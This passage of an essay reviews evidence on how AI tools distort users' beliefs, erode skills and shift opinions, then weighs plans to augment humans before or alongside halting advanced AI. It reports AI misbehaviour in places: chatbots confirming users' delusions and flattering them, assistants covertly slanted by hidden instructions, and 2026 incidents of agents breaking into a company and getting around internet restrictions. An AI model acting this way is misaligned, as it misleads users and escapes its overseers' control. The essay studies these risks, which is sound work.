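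The last effect is the most serious for the safety of hybrids, because people who have adopted the software's aims have no reason to correct it. Losing a skill matters most when people need it to notice errors or judge options. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

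### Accepting wrong answers

The evidence is strongest for wrong answers, which misled even the skin specialists in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Workplace evidence is less direct. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. A survey at a single point in time can't show that trust in AI caused people to think less. This one also relied on self-reports, and METR's trial with software developers found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Thinking less may also be sensible when the software is reliable.

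Sharma and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.) In 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example because the AI had confirmed a delusion or made something up. In 0.048 per cent, they found signs that such distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief.

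Most of the distortion came from the AI agreeing with users. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The users introduced these mistaken beliefs, and the AI made them more certain. The paper conservatively estimates that a popular chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, one in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations a day.

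These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the automated ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a person called moderate could count as severe. The researchers think they probably missed many cases, though, because a user who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the software what happened.

### Losing skill

The most striking evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of growth, in 28.4 per cent of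 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the result more worrying. But the study wasn't randomized, and a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had become worse at recognizing adenomas or had just got used to waiting for the software to point them out. A doctor could probably correct a habit of waiting faster than a loss of skill.

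A better-known study supports weaker conclusions. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between activity in different parts of the brain. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers warned of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up as people let software think for them.

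Stankovic and colleagues criticized the study's small sample, analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistent reporting of results. The findings also have simpler explanations: people remember little of a text they did not compose, and a brain doing less work is not necessarily damaged. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a final session with only 18 people, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help. This was their first time writing unaided in the study, whereas the people who had always written unaided had already practised three times.

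Steering a hybrid requires people to decide what they want and to judge whether a plan is good. Neither study measured whether people had become worse at these skills, so the colonoscopy evidence is at best a warning about them.

### Adopting the software's opinions and aims

Software can change what its users think by suggesting what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favor social media in one group and oppose it in the other.

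People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side in a given sentence. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, so laziness doesn't fully explain this. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided writers. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the unaided group to about its 58th percentile.

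Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30 per cent of those whose views it contradicted said so, as did 10 per cent of those it agreed with.

The 2023 study covered one topic, with one writing task and a survey a few minutes later. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who also worked on that study) and colleagues extended it in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments planned in advance, with 2,582 people in total, they again found that opinions moved towards the AI's position and that most people were unaware of its influence. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, on which many people already hold firm views. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*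 puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

People can also absorb a machine's bias when it gives no reasons. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed. Over time their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, became more biased too.

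AI set up to persuade people can have much larger effects. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier study of about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the change in opinion that followed a conversation with AI remained a month later.

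An AI can influence people without taking control from them. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, mostly because the AI gave them evidence, and few people would call that hijacking. The writing assistants are more troubling because people did not notice the influence and so could not decide whether to accept it.

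None of these experiments shows people adopting an AI's aims. They measured opinions on subjects such as social media, and a person can change their mind about the death penalty and still want a just society. The nearest evidence on aims comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, which looked for users whose value judgments had become untrue to their own values. The study found no actual cases, but its method relied on signs such as regret, and someone who had fully adopted the software's values would not regret it.

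The researchers did find people whose aims stayed the same while the software acted in their place. Some users asked for romantic messages to send word for word, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back to say "it wasn't me". Signs of this kind of harm appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. The potential for any of the harms the researchers studied was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent, counting moderate cases) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

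A hybrid can drift away from human values even if every person in it keeps theirs. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they work faster, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully than unaided work would, more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody chose.

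### Designing a hybrid to keep the person in charge

Most of these effects can occur without a hostile AI or a malicious company. Including a person in a hybrid is therefore not enough to keep it on course, and its makers and users have to plan how to keep that person steering.

One approach is to show alternatives. Most chatbots give a single answer, whereas Loom made it obvious that the model could have written something else. The alternatives have to differ in substance, which mode collapse makes harder, so a designer might ask the model for the best case against each suggestion or use a second model. None of the autocomplete experiments described here tested this approach. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, telling people about the bias, but according to Digital Watch, the warnings failed whether people saw them before or after writing.

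Asking people to think first works somewhat better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made 199 people do some thinking of their own, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's advice. People followed wrong advice less often than when they received the advice with an explanation, but still too often. The doctors in the dermatology study and the people judging faces also answered first, and many still deferred to the AI.

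Participants in Buçinca's study also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its model on such ratings may end up removing its safeguards.

Reversible decisions limit the damage when judgment fails. Software could hold a personal message for an hour before sending it, and an agent could work on a copy of the files and ask before spending money or deleting anything. Jakesch and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for slowing people down. In their study, the assistant's effect on what people wrote was about half as large among those who took four to six minutes as among those who took less than 160 seconds. But the participants chose their own pace, and the more careful writers may have been harder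 to influence anyway.

To preserve their skills, people need to practise without the tool, and the tool should leave some of the work to them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students to practise mathematics with or without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely removed the harm. This is the clearest evidence here that a tool's design can prevent skill loss, although the students were learning a skill, not keeping one they already had.

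Aviation has more experience with maintaining skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to handle the aircraft had held up fairly well despite years of automation. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognizing failed instruments. If other work is similar, people who use language models should practise judging and planning more than typing. A hospital could also schedule some colonoscopies without AI, both to give its doctors practice and to check whether their detection rates were falling.

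Independent checks are necessary because individuals can't see most of these effects in themselves. Gutoreva and colleagues want AI systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources, but a biased system could do all of this and still be biased. A stronger check would compare what people conclude with and without the tool. A researcher would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on opinions in the 2023 study. A large employer or a regulator could run that test, but an individual user couldn't.

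The supplier also needs limits, because a couple of hidden sentences were enough to bias the assistant in the 2023 study. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorization, and Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI then published the instructions so that outsiders could check them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT with training that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Publishing the model's instructions would not have exposed this change, because it was made through training. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users complained.

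Users noticed because the change was sudden and crude. They would be much less likely to notice a gradual one, so outsiders would need to ask each new version the same questions and publish the differences. That would help users only if they could keep the old version until the results were out.

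## The argument for augmenting people first and holding AI back, from 2023

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments in *Time* magazine to stop the training of the most powerful AI models worldwide and indefinitely. That week, he said that a sane planet would shut it all down and work on making people more intelligent. He has also summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment". In 2001, he had recommended the opposite order, with trustworthy AI first.

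He did not expect anyone to take the advice. He called augmentation a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and listed several others. One was to put people in brain scanners and flash a light whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true, so that they learned to do it less. Another was uploading, which he thought quite dangerous but less lethal than AI. His halt would have exempted AI trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, because it might speed up the work on augmenting people.

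Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025, in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development at every company, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They suggest several ways for humanity to use the time this would provide, and consider augmentation the most promising.

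### What Yudkowsky gave up and what he kept

Yudkowsky has dropped at least three premises of his earlier argument. In 2001 he expected people to be able to read an AI's goals in its code. Developers now "grow" AI, as he and Soares put it, and he expects the result to have motives quite unlike a person's. He had also expected friendliness to be a small part of the work, but he and Soares now think that alignment, though solvable, is far beyond today's researchers. He had dismissed a worldwide ban as impossible, but his present plan depends on one. He said in 2023 that he had assumed a halt had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it.

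Yudkowsky still thinks augmented people would have little chance in a race against AI. In If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares compare them to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology to compete with a Ford Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first. They also worry that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before anyone could finish an implant. They therefore reject augmentation as a strategy while AI development continues. Their plan needs many augmented researchers with years or decades to work.

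His 2008 warning that enhanced people might go mad applies less to his present plan. The people he now hopes for would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, which is only a little outside the ordinary human range. He and Soares expect such people to keep human emotions and motives. They think the remaining dangers are manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, but they concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. In 2001 he wanted AI to be blatantly more trustworthy than any human, but he now sets a lower standard for augmented people, who only have to be safer than an AI that nobody understands.

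### Knowing when you are right

Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve alignment for them. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that an AI able to solve alignment when the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have smarter people work on the problem, since they consider such people "pre-aligned" by the basic motives they share with other humans.

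Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers most lack the ability to tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists who believed they could turn lead into gold knew far less than modern physicists, who can do it by knocking particles out of lead nuclei, but they also could not tell that they were wrong. Such mistakes usually do limited harm, since a failed experiment ruins one alchemist and the others can learn from it. A failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, decades before clocks on satellites showed its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat abler than Einstein would notice their own rationalizations, and might eventually succeed whenever they expected to.

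The historical examples do not support this hope very well. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that did not work, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Great ability did not stop either man from being confidently wrong, and nobody knows whether slightly more ability would. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion of the 2025 interview, one participant suggested that if the problem is overconfidence, it would be easier for organizations to change their habits and insist on being very sure before they act.

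Another participant asked how someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. (IQ tests don't go that high, so the 2,000 only stands for a very large gap.) Someone replied that the person would not have to control the AI, only to design one whose goals matched people's. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but the designer would still have to know the design was right before anyone switched the AI on.

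### How abler people could lower the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment before he turned to human intelligence amplification (HIA), his name for augmentation. He made the case for it in November 2025, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, and the case against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One of his reasons for supporting augmentation is that Yudkowsky recommends it, so their views should not count as independent evidence for it. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants them. He thinks augmenting only morally good people would be impractical and unfair.

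He mainly argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to build an AI that does enormous harm than one that does enormous good. He also shares Bostrom's view that extra intelligence might help safety research more than AI development, because a superintelligence may have to be safe on the first attempt.

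Benson-Tilsen adds that augmentation might weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less to gain from taking a risk on AI. He later conceded that this effect is presumably not very large, since many developers want money, power or status.

He also thinks more capable developers would be more likely to see the danger. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while other people see a small number. If nearly all of the world's most capable people opposed building superintelligence, developers could no longer dismiss their critics as ignorant.

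There is evidence against this last argument. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. They understand the argument for that risk and continue anyway, partly because each expects someone else to build the technology if they don't. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* noted that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are doing anything about AI risk. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with choosing the right problem.

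### How they could raise it

Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument on his second list, but some give him pause. He distinguishes "Red" research, in which companies scale up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, the search for new ideas. Blue research depends more on difficult thinking, so augmentation would probably speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers. Red research would also benefit, because the companies that do it can afford to hire augmented people.

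Regulation would probably speed up less than either. It depends on explaining the danger to people, giving them time to take it in and negotiating agreements, and a lack of ideas isn't the main obstacle to any of these. The politicians and voters involved are also mostly adults, who would get little augmentation. Researchers could therefore get ahead of the people meant to regulate them.

Augmentation could be harmful even if it sped up safety research and AI development equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If augmentation doubled the speed of both from today, dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20. The solution would still come too late, and humanity would have ten fewer years to agree on a halt.

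Augmentation may also help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once, combine their results and employ moderately clever people to help. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on a superintelligence, and they have to understand why earlier ideas failed before they can usefully look for new ones. They may also need patience and humility, which an intervention aimed at IQ might not provide. Benson-Tilsen compares people who are more capable but no wiser to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

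He also found an answer to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which he had used to argue for augmentation. The present level of human intelligence may have a special merit, because laws, schools and customs have adapted to it. A sudden change in either direction would disrupt them, and governments would then be worse at regulating dangerous technology. This is a good reason to augment people slowly, but it does not show that they should never be augmented.

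Several of these dangers would be much smaller under a halt, because there would be no AI companies for augmented people to join. However, Benson-Tilsen expects that governments could stop Red research but probably not Blue research. If Blue research continued, augmentation would speed it up.

### Biology is slow, and software depends on AI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen mostly want biological augmentation. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, invites scientists, investors and policymakers to get in touch, and lists papers on selecting embryos, editing their genes and editing the brains of adults. Benson-Tilsen favours changing or selecting the genes of future children. He thinks that large studies have already taught researchers enough about which genes affect intelligence, and that they mainly lack the stem-cell technology to use that knowledge.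 One step would be to grow eggs and sperm in the laboratory.

In his 2026 essay *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 to 20 years for augmented children to grow up, and admits that reprogenetics would be almost useless if human-level AI arrived within 15. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant gave an optimistic estimate that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic augmentation technically possible in five to ten years. Adding the years of childhood gives 20 to 30 years before the first augmented researchers could start work. Another participant guessed about 50 years, because regulators would want to see one slightly modified generation grow up safely before they allowed larger changes.

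Benson-Tilsen expects augmenting adults to take decades too, although it sounds faster. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent. Each attempt could take months or years and would produce a single result, and an adult brain is less flexible than a child's and hard to reach through the skull. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, proposes developing brain implants, uploads or engineered brains before human-level AI arrives. A reply to the post said that neither uploads nor good enough implants were likely to come in time.

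Benson-Tilsen replies that augmented people would be valuable even if they arrived late, because nobody can be sure that AI will come soon. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance of an AI that kills everyone, and augmented people end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, humanity's chance of surviving until the danger ends rises by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the gain is about 1 point. The arithmetic is right, but it also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first. At 5 per cent a year, humanity has only a 13 per cent chance of reaching year 40. Halving the yearly chance would raise that to 36 per cent, a much larger gain than speeding up augmentation by ten years would bring.

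Cheaper biological measures exist. A reader of *New cause area*, a March 2026 post recommending augmentation to charitable donors, claimed that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. The post's author agreed that this was a fantastic use of money. His only objections were that humanity most needs more people of exceptional ability, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated once the lead is gone.

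Software can augment people now, without surgery or a wait for children to grow up, and they can stop using it. But someone who uses a language model to look for flaws in an alignment plan relies on the kind of system whose safety is in question. If the model tends to miss some kind of flaw, the researcher may miss it too, and in the experiments with writing assistants, few people noticed when the assistant was slanted. Yudkowsky and Soares are prepared to use AI more narrowly, through systems built specifically to speed up biotechnology.

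Calling the use of language models "augmentation first" is also misleading, since somebody has to build the model before anyone can think with it. Governments could, however, stop AI development at a level that people can still supervise, and let people use the AI that exists at that point.

### Raising people and AI together

Some writers would enhance people and AI together instead of putting either first. Francesco Albert Bosco Cortese's *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposed that an AI should bring people up to its next level of intelligence before each improvement to itself. The AI would devise a test of whether humans were as intelligent as it was about to become, then find a way to alter their nervous systems until they passed. Nobody would ever be superintelligent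 compared with anyone else. Cortese thought it wrong to let any single agent decide humanity's future, however kind it was.

Cortese presents this as a way to avoid having to give an AI goals that survive while it rewrites itself. But the requirement to wait for people is itself such a goal, because an AI that dropped it would leave everyone behind. Its designers would still have to solve the problem for at least this one rule.

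The scheme would also be slow. Cortese notes that an AI can change itself as easily as someone edits a file, whereas a person whose brain changed too quickly might not remain the same person. Suppose an AI could improve itself in a day, but raising people to match took a year. The AI could then improve only once a year, while a rival without the rule could improve 365 times. The scheme therefore needs a worldwide ban on other such AIs. It also needs a plan for people who refuse to have their brains altered. If everyone accepted, the world would have billions of superintelligent people, any of whom might want to use a catastrophic weapon.

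### Stopping at tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants AI to remain a tool for people. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and still leave people in charge. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist does nothing until someone gives it a protein. Aguirre would permit "Tool AI" of this kind and forbid systems that combine all three properties. Humanity might build more powerful systems later, once it had learned to do so safely and had collectively decided to.

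This would in effect extend the cyborg period by law. Hybrids would remain the most capable thinkers in many fields because nobody could legally build a machine to replace the human part. This approach could help people immediately, unlike the biological plan.

To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes counting the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and setting hard caps on both. The limits could be built into the specialized chips, which only a handful of companies make. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine the three properties, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. He would require safety guarantees before anyone built the most dangerous of these systems.

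Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that AI would keep improving under such caps, because researchers find ways to do more with the same computing power. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a cap left unchanged for ten years would end up allowing systems that would have needed about a thousand times the permitted computing power at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would become harder as it began to cover more ordinary computers.

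Autonomy is also difficult to limit, because a tool becomes an agent when its user stops checking what it does. A regulator who inspects only the software might not notice the change. Software companies already leave much of their agents' work without human review.

### Comparing the orders with invented figures

A rough calculation can show what the choice of order depends on. All the figures in the table are invented. Each risk is the chance of a permanent catastrophe, given that humanity has survived the earlier risks. Under the first order, for example, the chance of survival is 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69 per cent.

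| Order | Risks, in sequence | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 30% from AI, then 1% from augmentation under trustworthy AI | 69% |
| Augmentation first | 5% from waiting, 5% from augmented people, 15% from the later AI | 77% |
| Waiting without augmentation | 5% from waiting, 20% from the later AI, 1% from augmentation afterwards | 75% |

On these figures, augmentation first does better than AI first only if the risk from the later AI is below about 23 per cent, so the delay and the augmented researchers together have to cut the risk from AI by roughly a quarter. AI first also does better if either the risk from waiting or the risk from augmented people rises from 5 per cent to more than about 14 per cent.

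The third row matters because a long halt would help even if nobody became more intelligent. One participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argued that alignment is a young, poorly funded field that mainly needs more time and money. If time alone cut the risk from AI to less than about 18 per cent, waiting without augmentation would be the best of the three orders. Advocates of augmentation tend to compare it with AI at its present pace, so they credit augmentation with what the halt would achieve by itself.

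The 30 per cent is the hardest of the invented figures to replace with a real one. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as saying both that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be reasonable and, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. One expert's estimates would not differ this much if they rested on a settled method. Better evidence would come from safety tests that correctly predicted how new models behaved after release, especially when those models could detect that they were being tested.

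The risk from waiting depends on the length of the wait. Historians of nuclear near misses and specialists in engineered pandemics could help estimate the yearly risk. A total risk of 5 per cent over 30 years is about 0.17 per cent a year. At half a per cent a year, the total would be 14 per cent, and building AI first and augmenting people first would be almost equally risky. Some participants in the discussion of Yudkowsky's interview also feared that dictatorships with today's technology might spread during a long pause and never fall. Others replied that the world had been getting more democratic, and that an AI that obeyed only its owners would make a global dictatorship more likely.

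The most useful evidence on the risk from augmented people would be long studies of people who had received modest augmentation, tracking rare changes in character as well as test scores. Such studies might take as long as the halt itself. The 1 per cent figure in the first and third rows matters least, because even at 5 per cent the first order would still give a 67 per cent chance of survival.

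The 15 per cent depends on whether more capable researchers would do more for safety than for dangerous AI, and on whether they would know when they were right. Psychologists could begin to test the second point now by asking researchers of differing ability how confident they are in their answers to hard new problems, and checking whether the most capable are better at judging their own success. A negative result would seriously weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

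The figures in the table also depend on the halt lasting. If a failed halt left AI to less careful developers, and the risk were 40 per cent instead of 30, the chance of survival would be 59 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, trying to augment people first would then be better than building AI at once only if the halt had at least a 57 per cent chance of lasting.

### Whether either delay could last

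A halt on AI is in one respect more practical than it was in 2001, because the leading models need enormous data centres, which governments can find, and chips that few companies can make. Yudkowsky's old picture of a lone programmer in a basement fits Blue research better than it fits these models, and a 30-year halt would have to deal with that research too.

AI developers have shown that they can pause training, at least briefly. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month an OpenAI agent got around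 restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

These pauses were meant to let companies fix particular faults and then continue, but a plan that relies on augmented children would need a halt of 20 to 30 years. By early October, governments had not taken on the task of imposing one either. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

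It is too late to delay augmentation by software, because software that raises people's abilities is already in general use, under the ordinary rules on AI, privacy and product safety. The European Union's AI Act forbids AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, which would cover some of the ways a hybrid's human part could lose control. Existing policy already delays augmentation by brain implant in the United States, where the FDA regulates implants as medical devices. A company that wanted to sell them to healthy people would have to show that the benefit justified the surgery.

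The law is strictest on genetic modification. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, a few of them with exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA from considering trials of such pregnancies. Selecting among unmodified embryos is less restricted. American companies already sell tests that predict a future child's intelligence, though not very accurately. British law limits embryo testing to medical conditions.

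Many governments therefore restrict the augmentation that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend and permit the AI development they want to stop. Aguirre, who also wants to stop AI development, cites existing limits on human bioengineering as proof that people can decide not to use a technology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who disagree about augmentation can still cooperate on shutting down AI, and argue about the rest once the danger has passed.

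Opposition to genetic augmentation goes beyond fears about safety. Readers of *New cause area* objected that it revives eugenics, and that people who consider another group genetically inferior have usually treated that group badly. One imagined Bulgaria adopting augmentation, neighbouring Romania banning it, and Bulgarians then looking down on Romanians. The post's author wants the technology to be cheap, voluntary and open to all parents, but as his critic replied, its inventors would not decide how governments used it.

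Halting AI requires much wider agreement than augmenting people. Augmentation could start in one willing country, and a participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested Singapore or Costa Rica. A halt on AI has to include every country able to build it until the augmented children have grown up and finished their work.
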